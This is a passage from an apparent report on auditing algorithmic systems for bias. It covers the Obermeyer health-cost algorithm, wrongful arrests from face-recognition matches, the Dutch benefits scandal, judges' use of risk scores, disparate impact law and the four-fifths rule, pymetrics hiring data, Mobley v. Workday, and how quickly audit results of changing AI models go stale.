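ProPublica had no evidence of what a judge would have done with Bernard Parker without his COMPAS score. In other cases, hospital records, arrest files, a parliamentary inquiry and experiments on judges have supplied some evidence of what would have happened without the software.

### A health score that predicted cost

American hospitals run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to pick candidates. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Buolamwini and Gebru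 had to test the services they audited from outside, but this team had the software's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later medical records.

The hospital scored patients every year. It automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked the doctors of patients above the 55th to consider enrolling them. Although the software did not use race, Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney function than white patients with the same score.

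The software's developers trained it to predict a patient's medical costs in the following year, and hospitals treated its forecasts as a measure of need. It predicted cost about equally well for both races. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of doctors and doctors' behaviour all reduce the care that Black patients get. Because the software accurately predicted this lower spending, it ranked Black patients below equally sick white patients. The score would pass the test Northpointe proposed for COMPAS with cost as the outcome, but not with illness.

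The COMPAS data similarly uses arrests as a stand-in for crimes. But unlike Broward County, the hospital had a more direct measure to compare with its stand-in, because it had its patients' blood tests and diagnoses.

The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the white patient just above the 97th percentile with the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick, which raised the Black share of the patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

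No hospital could make those swaps in practice, because they rely on knowing how sick each patient turned out to be. When the team trained a new program to predict chronic conditions, 26.7% of its highest-risk group were Black, compared with 14.1% for a program trained the same way to predict cost. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, write that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the share to 46.5%. The experiment suggests a much smaller increase, though the share would still nearly double.

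Doctors made the final decisions, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.83). Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%. So the doctors corrected little or none of the disparity. The comparison does not show whom they would have chosen without a score, because the score determined which patients they were asked to consider.

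The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried predicting a mix of health and cost, which cut the excess to 7,758.

This is unusually good evidence of what caused a disparity in a deployed system, but the evidence of harm is less direct. Nobody followed the sick patients who missed a place to see whether they got worse, and the study relies on the assumption, which hospitals share, that the sickest patients benefit most. It names no victims, and patients who were passed over would probably never have known it.

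### Arrests after a face match

The victims of face-recognition errors are easier to identify. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after software matched his photograph to a surveillance image. He was detained for 30 hours, according to the technology site TechYes. Prosecutors apologised, and the police department admitted to "sloppy investigative work". Williams sued with the help of the ACLU and settled with the city in 2024. The settlement is not a court's finding about what happened, but under it Detroit officers may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a photo lineup, according to Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* (2026).

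Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, also describe the case of Kimberlee Williams. Someone was withdrawing money from other people's accounts in Maryland, and a bank investigator emailed the thief's picture to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through face-recognition software and sent back Williams's name. She lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, but she spent six months in jail. Without the match, police would have had no reason to suspect her. The claim that the software caused the harm is therefore much stronger than in Parker's case, since a judge would have had to decide what to do with Parker anyway.

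A facial recognition match leads to an arrest only if officers act on it. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, spent more than five months in custody over bank thefts in North Dakota. According to her lawsuit, police in Fargo and West Fargo had the same match from Clearview AI. West Fargo declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match, while a Fargo detective obtained a warrant (Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*). If the lawsuit is right, the case is close to a natural experiment on how officers' decisions affect whether a match leads to an arrest.

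A photo lineup can repeat a facial recognition error, though police often treat it as corroboration. The software returns people who look like the suspect, and police then fill the lineup with people who look like the chosen photograph rather than the suspect. A witness is then likely to pick the software's candidate. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups tainted this way. Jalil Richardson spent 86 days in custody after an 85% match to a man who had sold a stolen car in Jacksonville, Florida, 400 miles from Richardson's home. The sheriff's office denies that the match was the deciding factor, but Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) identified only one other investigative step, a lineup shown to the witness and his brother.

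These cases are stronger evidence that the software contributed to harm than that a disparity did. Most of the people on Yu and Wessler's list are Black, which fits NIST's finding that many algorithms produce more false matches for African American faces. The same pattern would appear if police searched for Black suspects more often or held more photographs of Black people, and a list of arrests isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. A correct match can also put an innocent person in jail. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes a sex offender who used a supermarket manager's Facebook photographs on a dating app. The software correctly identified the manager from the photographs, and police arrested him.

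Court rulings so far are better evidence of what the law is than of what happened. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit against a police detective proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)). Osorio had been at work in Nebraska when someone tried to cash a false cheque in Kentucky, according to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*. The detective had asked the judge to decide on the written claims alone, so the judge had to assume that Osorio's account was true.

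Sworn testimony is stronger evidence. A Reno officer arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's software mistook him for a banned customer, even though Killinger was carrying identification in his own name. According to Killinger's complaint, quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened and that nothing had corroborated the match.

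### Counting the cases

In 2024 the ACLU knew of at least seven such arrests in the United States. By September 2026 Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, put the number at 16 or more. Part of the rise comes from arrests that were discovered late. Yu and Wessler's list of 14 includes nine arrests made before 2024, so the ACLU's count missed at least two, and Kimberlee Williams's 2021 arrest became widely known only in 2026. The list leaves out Richardson, Osorio and Jason Vernau, whom other sources name. Adding them gives 17, more than any published total.

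Public incident databases collect such cases more systematically but depend on the same news reports. Contributors to the AI Incident Database submit articles, and editors group them into numbered incidents. The OECD's monitor gathers news stories automatically and publishes summaries labelled as AI-generated.

The number of cases counted as one incident varies in these databases. Osorio's arrest has its own entry with three press reports (AI Incident Database's *Wrongfully arrested individuals*). Another entry there covers seven arrested people with one report, and gives a single date in January 2025 although some of the arrests were years earlier. *Incident 815* covers many more cases, all from one Washington Post investigation. A chart of incidents per year would therefore show when journalists published and how editors grouped their stories. The OECD's entries have the same problem. *AI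 Misidentification Leads to False Arrests and Wrongful Detentions in U.S. Policing* (2026) combines Lipps's case with that of a Baltimore student whom a camera system wrongly reported as carrying a gun.

Calculating a rate from these counts would require knowing how many searches police ran and how many led to an arrest. The counts themselves are also uncertain, because police need not always disclose that they used the software. The Reno lawsuit alleges thousands of unlawful arrests in that city alone, though an arrest made without corroborating evidence is not always an arrest of the wrong person. The databases can prove that a type of harm has happened and point investigators to the people involved, but they cannot show whether face recognition causes more wrongful arrests than the eyewitness identifications it partly replaces.

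In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that harm from chatbots that adapt to each user depends on how that user experiences the conversation, so auditors should help users report harm as it occurs. The paper covers only harms that people can recognise in themselves. This would exclude the patients in Obermeyer's study, who had no way to see how the software had ranked them.

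### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands had far more victims, and official inquiries have examined how the harm came about. The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare allowances, often tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee published its findings in December 2020 as *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), and the government resigned the following month.

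The Dutch tax authority used a risk-classification model to choose applications for officials to check by hand, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the officials who checked high-scoring applications were not told why the model had selected them.

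But the parliamentary committee put most of the blame on people and rules. Under an "all or nothing" reading of the law, parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs lost the whole allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't account for €500 might have to repay all €10,000. Ministers and parliament had made the law strict, and the country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until 2019. Officials also investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to all the parents who used them. A government advisory committee had already found "institutional bias" in 2019 in one such case, which involved about 300 parents.

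A family could come under suspicion because of the model's score or because investigators distrusted its childcare agency, so we can't tell from the total number of victims how many the algorithm selected. Removing nationality from the model would have ended one form of discrimination, but the repayment rule would still have ruined families selected in other ways.

### What would the judge have decided?

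Tracing a disparity in a court risk score to harm requires comparing judges' decisions with and without the score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2023) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, in some cases and not in others. Across about 1,900 cases, the score had little overall effect on bail decisions or defendants' later behaviour, and little effect on racial differences. There were weak signs that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

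A second analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Ben-Michael and colleagues, found that seeing the recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. Following the recommendations automatically would generally have produced worse decisions and would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on non-white defendants more often than on white ones. The judge's discretion therefore largely kept the score's disparity from affecting defendants.

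Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law made judges consider a risk score when setting bail. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), she found a small rise in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits, and slightly more missed court dates and new crimes. After she accounted for regional differences in trends, the scores had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

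Risk scores had more influence on sentencing in Virginia. Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, but they found no robust evidence that re-offending fell. Judges often gave young defendants lenient sentences despite their high scores, because they saw youth as a reason for mercy. In the 2019 version of the study, racial disparities grew in the courts that seemed to rely on the scores most. Stevenson had found no such effect in Kentucky.

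Decisions made without risk scores are not necessarily fairer. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated bail decisions in New York City. Following an algorithm's ranking could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. It could also have reduced racial disparities. Because nobody could know what jailed defendants would have done if released, the team compared strict judges with lenient ones. Stevenson and Doleac offer a reason for caution about such estimates. A judge who releases a risky 19-year-old may be pursuing a different goal from the algorithm, and the simulation counts that as a mistake. The simulation also assumes that judges would follow the ranking, which they mostly didn't do in Wisconsin or, after a while, in Kentucky.

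### Disparities along a hiring pipeline

A disparity can also change between the first decision and the last when several people are involved. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) covers about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, from 2017 to 2022. An analyst turns an employer's requirements into search terms, and TalentClue, a commercial platform, returns matching profiles. The analyst then draws up a shortlist, and the employer chooses from it.

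Women were 51.5% of the registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for full-time jobs, 9.0% of women reached the shortlist, compared with 11.9% of men, while women did slightly better for part-time jobs. The agency also matched women to vacancies with minimum salaries that were on average €1,147 lower than those for men. So although similar numbers of women and men were hired, their jobs may not have been equally good.

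Candidates aged 16 to 25 were the least likely to be shortlisted, but hiring rates were similar across ages. Differences by origin grew between the shortlist and the agency's referrals to employers. Candidates from other EU countries reached the shortlist 56% as often as Spanish candidates, and the agency forwarded them to employers 39% as often. For candidates from outside the EU, the ratio fell from 63% to 15%.

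The last figure is doubtful. Galdón-Clavell reports a non-EU group of 242 people and a forwarding rate of 0.077%, but forwarding just one of 242 people would give a rate of 0.41%, so the two numbers can't describe the same group. She treats all the results on origin as only indicative, since the data don't cover language, qualifications or experience. The hiring figures should also be read with caution, because the agency doesn't systematically record what happens after it sends a shortlist.

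TalentClue did not disclose how it ranks candidates, and the agency did not record the analysts' search terms or the profiles that the searches left out. Galdón-Clavell could therefore measure the gaps at each stage but could not say how much came from the software, the analysts or the mix of candidates. To find out, the agency would have to keep those records and compare each set of search results with everyone eligible for the job.

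## How has discrimination law shaped what auditors measure?

The Barcelona audit could not determine what caused the gaps it measured. Under American employment law, a plaintiff can open a case with a statistical gap and no evidence of intent to discriminate, although she has to link the gap to a particular practice. Auditors of hiring software have taken much of their method from this law. They often sort people into the groups that the statutes protect, compare the groups' selection rates, and treat a ratio of 80% as the line between acceptable and suspect.

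### From intent to outcomes

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The most obvious breach is disparate treatment, or treating someone differently on purpose. Kelly Trindel, of the hiring-software company pymetrics, gives the example of a recruiter who discards a résumé because the name suggests the applicant is Black. Audits that use matched résumés are good at detecting this.

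The Supreme Court extended discrimination law beyond intent in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. The requirements applied to everyone, and the lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose. But 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men, and white employees who had got those jobs without diplomas before the diploma requirement were doing them well. The Court ruled that an employer may not use a requirement that disproportionately excludes Black applicants unless it is related to job performance, whatever the employer's motives. Congress wrote this doctrine, called disparate impact, into Title VII in 1991.

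Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, set out the three steps that courts generally follow.

1. The plaintiff shows that an apparently neutral practice leads to systematically different outcomes for a protected group. For software, this generally means a statistical comparison.
2. The employer can answer that the practice is a business necessity, meaning that it is demonstrably related to a legitimate business goal.
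3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff has to prove that there was a less discriminatory alternative, which would have served the same goal with less disparate impact and without undue hardship. If she can't, she loses.

The first step suits auditors who can't see inside a system. They need to know who applied, each applicant's group and whom the software passed, but they don't need the code or anyone's emails. They can calculate selection rates on the day of the decision, without knowing how the rejected applicants would have performed, which they would need to know to calculate error rates. Selection rates don't show whether the software picked the right people, but the law leaves that question to the second step, where the employer has to produce the evidence.

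The legal concept of intent is hard to apply to most software, but Cen and colleagues note two possible exceptions. Some lawyers think that using race or sex as an input to a program should be grounds for a disparate treatment claim, and others have begun to ask whether the written reasoning of newer AI models could count as evidence of intent.

### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the federal agencies that enforce employment law adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, the agencies generally regard a practice as having adverse impact if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. If an employer interviews 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, the impact ratio is 35/50, or 0.70, so the practice fails. The rule gives officials a quick way to choose which employers to look at. A smaller gap can still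 count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if few people applied.

Computer scientists often treat the four-fifths rule, a screening test, as the law itself. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, point out that failing the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. They write that only employment regulators short of resources use it, and only outside court, while judges give more weight to significance tests. Researchers turned the rule into a formula, named it "disparate impact", and built it into popular software toolkits for checking fairness.

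The disparate impact formula divides the minority group's rate by the majority's, whereas the four-fifths rule divides each group's rate by the highest. If a program selects 40% of the majority and 60% of a minority, the formula gives 1.5, which passes, but under the rule the majority's ratio is 0.67, below the threshold of 0.8. The result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. A program that passes 98% of one group and 90% of another has a ratio of 0.92 for passes, well above the threshold, but it rejects the second group five times as often.

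The formula also doesn't specify whom to compare, which lawyers dispute. Watkins and colleagues imagine a check on whether the fire service in Brooklyn hires too few women. The benchmark could be the population of Brooklyn, where the firefighters serve, or of all of New York City, where the applicants live. Plaintiffs have lost cases because they chose too broad a population.

### Small samples and significance tests

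A ratio alone doesn't show whether a gap could be due to chance. The usual test divides the gap between two selection rates by the variation that chance would produce:

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

$s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two groups' selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are their numbers of applicants, and $\hat p$ is the combined selection rate. If the software treated the groups alike, $z$ would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time.

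Suppose a firm selects six of ten men and four of ten women. The impact ratio is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule, but $z$ is only 0.89. If every applicant had an even chance of selection, a gap of two or more people would still occur about half the time. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50% and 48%, the ratio is 0.96, which passes, but $z$ is 2.8. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, but few people would think it justified a lawsuit. An auditor who requires both a low ratio and a significant difference avoids both problems but misses small gaps that affect very many people.

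Reliable tests can also disagree. If a firm selects 15 of 20 men and eight of 20 women, the chi-square test, which is equivalent to the $z$ test here, gives a p-value of 0.025. Fisher's exact test, which counts every possible way of distributing the 23 places, gives 0.054. At the conventional threshold of 0.05, the gap is significant only on the chi-square test, and Watkins and colleagues note that the court then has to decide on the facts of the case.

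### Two jobs with opposite gaps

The level at which an auditor pools applications can matter more than the choice of test. In an invented example, an employer uses one program to screen applicants for two jobs, and 100 people from each group apply for each job.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 | 2.8 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 | 2.8 |
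| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 | 0 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule by a statistically significant margin, but selection rates are equal when the jobs are combined. Someone from group B who wanted the first job isn't helped by the program favoring group B in the second. The federal guidelines prevent this cancellation because they apply to each job separately. But an outside company that screens applicants for hundreds of employers has data on all of them and can easily publish a single total.

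### Four million applications through one vendor

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained such data from pymetrics. Applicants to its clients play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each role, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database, then uses it to classify each applicant as recommended or not. The dataset has 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

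In the pooled data, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio to the white rate is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, so every group passes the four-fifths rule.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had given their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Testing hundreds of positions produces some significant gaps by chance, so they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives to 5%. This cut the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82, or 10.6% of the 772 they could test. For Asian applicants, the corrected count was 47 of 883, or 5.3%.

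Of all applications from Black applicants, 25.87% went to positions with adverse impact against Black people, and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants went to positions with adverse impact against Asian people. The shortfall in recommendations was smaller. Had the models recommended Black applicants to those positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, they would have made 11,513 more recommendations, equal to 7.45% of all applications from Black people. The equivalent for Asian applicants was 29,320, or 3.75%.

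Even grouping positions by occupation hid most of the adverse impact. Of the broad occupational groups in the study, only architecture and engineering had average ratios below 0.8, for both Black and Asian applicants. The cancellation in the invented example did not occur for sex. Only 17 positions had adverse impact against women and one against men.

The results have limits as legal evidence. About 60% of applicants gave no information on race, and Bommasani and colleagues expect this hides some adverse impact because it removes positions from the test. Only 16% of applicants said they lived in the United States, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. The study therefore uses the American standard partly as a benchmark, and its percentages don't estimate how often US employers broke US law. The team also couldn't see whom the employers hired. They assume that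 a client with thousands of applicants rarely looks at someone the software didn't recommend, which is plausible but unmeasured.

### Why earlier audits found little

pymetrics (2023) told customers that it "proactively" removed bias from each algorithm to comply with federal rules, and outside academics had partly confirmed this. The company funded Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), to check its process, and four of the eight authors were its own employees. In a companion white paper, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, explain what the company claimed to do. It tested candidate models against the four-fifths rule before deployment and retrained those that failed. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the academics inspected seven models and found that pymetrics had indeed constrained them to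 avoid adverse impact during training.

That finding is compatible with the later one. The academics examined how pymetrics made its models, and Bommasani and colleagues examined what the models did with real applicants. A model can pass on its developer's data and fail when a different mix of people applies for a particular job. Nobody has shown that this explains the 82 positions, but the earlier audit could not have detected such a failure because it stopped before deployment. The test-set results were more reassuring than those from the deployed system.

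A 2023 paper by pymetrics researchers did use results from real applicants and also found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. It pooled data from all positions, and Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled theirs. Official guidance for New York City's audit law appears to allow vendors to pool data this way.

### Proving that a fairer program exists

Adverse impact isn't illegal if the employer can justify it and the plaintiff can't name a less discriminatory alternative. Bommasani and colleagues couldn't say whether pymetrics could have built less discriminatory models at similar cost. Plaintiffs are usually in a worse position to find out. Cen and colleagues describe someone who tries to train a fairer version of a large screening model but lacks the computing power and the data. When she asks for the company's data or a copy of the model, the company claims trade secrecy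 and the judge agrees.

Under one proposal, the plaintiff would show that a fairer model could exist, without building one. Each possible model has a loss (a measure of how bad its predictions are) and a gap between the groups' selection rates. For each size of gap there is a lowest achievable loss, and these points form a curve called a Pareto frontier. Suppose the disputed model has a loss of 0.40 and a gap of 12 percentage points. If the frontier at a loss of 0.40 lies at a gap of 5 points, the company could have had an equally accurate model with less than half the gap. If the disputed model is on the frontier, any fairer model would predict worse, and the plaintiff's claim fails.

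Finding the frontier normally means training many large models. Cen and colleagues derived a formula for an upper bound on it that depends on model size and the amount of training data, so a plaintiff could train as few as seven small models and extrapolate to the large one. The plaintiff would still need a small sample of the training data and an estimate of the model's size from the defendant. The experiments used synthetic data, and the formula covers only one measure of loss and one of fairness, so a judge is unlikely to rely on it until someone tests it on a real hiring system.

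### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact liability. A month later the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, dropped its pending disparate impact cases and cut funding to state agencies that brought similar ones, according to National Law Review's *The Death of Disparate Impact?* (2026). Mondaq's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Title VII Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* mentions a reported directive to close all remaining disparate impact complaints by 23 September 2025. On 4 June 2026 the EEOC adopted a national enforcement plan that prioritizes intentional discrimination.

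Five days later the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026) lists three corrections the opinion proposed. Employers would need to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Plaintiffs would have to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity and would have to identify an equally effective alternative.

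Plaintiffs already had to do something close to the last two, as the three steps show. The larger change is to the employer's defence. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer whose test has adverse impact must show through a formal study that the test is job-related. The Office of Legal Counsel would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. If courts extended that presumption to screening software, an audit finding a large gap would rarely lead to liability, because almost any vendor can describe its product as helpful.

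The opinion binds only the EEOC. It doesn't amend Title VII, and the 1978 guidelines are still in the federal code. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and many state laws keep the disparate impact standard. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) reports that some states have recently strengthened it. The opinion also doesn't address the federal law on age discrimination, which matters for the largest pending case about hiring software.

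### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023, after employers that used its recruiting system rejected him more than 100 times. One rejection came at about 1:30 on a weekend morning, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, and he concluded that no person had read his application. The timing is decent evidence that the rejection was automated, but not that it was discriminatory.

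The case has gone furthest on disparate impact. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and held that Workday was not an employment agency, but she let the remaining claims proceed on the theory that it might have acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people with age claims to join the case, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed, even for applicants who lived elsewhere, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday runs the tools from its headquarters in California (*The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris). In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify classes alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. They argue that Workday applied the same screening design for all its customers, so the court could settle the question of discrimination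 for everyone at once.

Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked the judge to disband the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says two companies built the three disputed features, each customer chooses whether to switch them on, and employers make the decisions. It says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000. It also says applicants describe the same mixture of rejection and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

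These are one side's arguments, and the judge will hear them on 9 March 2027. If the point about age data is right, the plaintiffs can't yet take the first step for their largest group. An auditor can't calculate selection rates by group without group labels, however good the other records are.

The 2026 hiring study could help either side. It is evidence that software from a single vendor can have adverse impact that doesn't show up in the totals. But the impact varied from job to job, and Workday argues that the court would have to examine each job separately. Job-by-job analysis detects discrimination well, but it may not suit a class action, which depends on an answer common to everyone. pymetrics trained its models for particular roles, so the study's relevance to Workday depends on how much Workday's tools differ between customers, which is in dispute.

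### Arguments over the doctrine

The main argument for disparate impact is that unintended exclusion harms an applicant as much as deliberate exclusion does. With software, there is often nobody whose intent a plaintiff could prove. Mobley would have no federal claim left if intent were required. EEOC commissioner Kalpana Kotagal objected to the 2026 enforcement plan on similar grounds, citing the growing use of AI tools that can contain biases. The doctrine also gives companies a reason to test their products, and pymetrics designed its checks around the four-fifths rule.

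The Office of Legal Counsel regards that incentive as the problem. It argues that some disparities between groups are inevitable, and that an employer who fears liability for them will make decisions by race. Retraining a model until its selection rates for each race meet a target, as pymetrics said it did, is arguably an example. Defenders can answer that the law never required equal rates, since an employer can keep a test that predicts performance if nobody can find an equally good and fairer one. That answer is less convincing if the business necessity defence is expensive in practice, because a cautious employer may adjust its selection rates rather than pay to validate a test.

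It also matters why the rates differ. If applicants from one group have less of a skill that the job needs, an accurate test will have adverse impact, and removing that impact will mean selecting less accurately or treating the groups differently. The dispute over COMPAS involved a similar conflict. If the test instead measures something irrelevant, the employer loses nothing by dropping it. Selection rates alone don't show which case applies, so the statistics that auditors usually publish can't settle the argument.

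European Union law has a similar concept, indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule is unlawful if it would put people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The directive sets no numerical threshold like four-fifths. Because the means have to be necessary, the defendant has to address less harmful alternatives when justifying the rule, whereas under Title VII the plaintiff has to prove that an alternative existed.

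### What selection rates leave out

American law has made auditors good at detecting one kind of harm, a gap in selection rates between recorded groups. They are likely to miss harm to groups that nobody recorded or that are too small to test, and harm to people who share no protected characteristic.

In the pymetrics data, about 10% of the people who applied to four positions got no recommendation. If each application had independently had a 41.8% chance of rejection, the average across the dataset, about 3% would have got none. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% got none, but that figure rests on only about 20 people. pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer, so one poor session can affect someone's applications to several companies. Discrimination law gives such a person no remedy unless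 the rejections also fall more heavily on a protected group.

Bommasani and colleagues attribute the pattern to many employers' reliance on a single vendor. For comparison, they reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and found that rejections there were close to independent. But the earlier researchers had designed the résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so employers who judged them accurately would also tend to reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well the applicants would have done the jobs, so they can't tell shared errors from shared correct judgements.

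A low-quality test can also pass. A program that rejected half of all applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1 at every large employer, and an auditor who checked only the ratio would approve it. An employer has to defend a test's relevance only after a plaintiff has shown a disparity, so it might never have to show that this program measures anything. Experts quoted in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* suggest that there have been few lawsuits over hiring software because many applicants don't know that employers use it.

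## How long does an audit of a changing system stay valid?

The pymetrics records end in December 2022, and the Gender Shades error rates describe software that customers can no longer use. Anyone who relies on these figures needs to know their temporal validity, the period over which an audit result still accurately describes the audited system. Facchini (2026) stresses in *Auditing a Moving Target* that the result itself does not show when that period has ended.

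An audit result can stop being true for several reasons.

- The maker releases a new version. All three companies in Gender Shades did so within seven months.
- The maker changes something behind the same name, such as a safety filter or a default setting. Facchini cites Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found large differences in how the same models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code.
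- The users or the data change. A rental program with fixed rules will have a different false positive rate if a recession changes who pays late.
- The customer changes the settings, for example by lowering the confidence threshold for a face match.
- The maker tunes the system to the test, so that it passes the audit and still fails on tasks that the auditor didn't check.

### One audit, repeated over thirteen months

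Facchini directly measured how long audits stay valid, using language models that customers use over the internet and that the provider can change or withdraw. The study doesn't cover models that an organisation runs on its own computers, because the organisation decides when those change.

The test imitated a tool that an investment fund might use. A model read a startup pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's gender, origin and university varied, which gave 216 profiles. Each model judged every profile 25 times. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total to models from five providers.

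By September 2026 only one of the four original models was still available in the same way. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the company hosting DeepSeek's model had withdrawn it from the service that Facchini used. The remaining model was OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, whose name includes a date because it is meant to be a fixed version. It received identical prompts each time. The table shows some of the effects on the amount invested, in standard deviations.

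| Effect on the investment | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university rather than non-elite | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder rather than male | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
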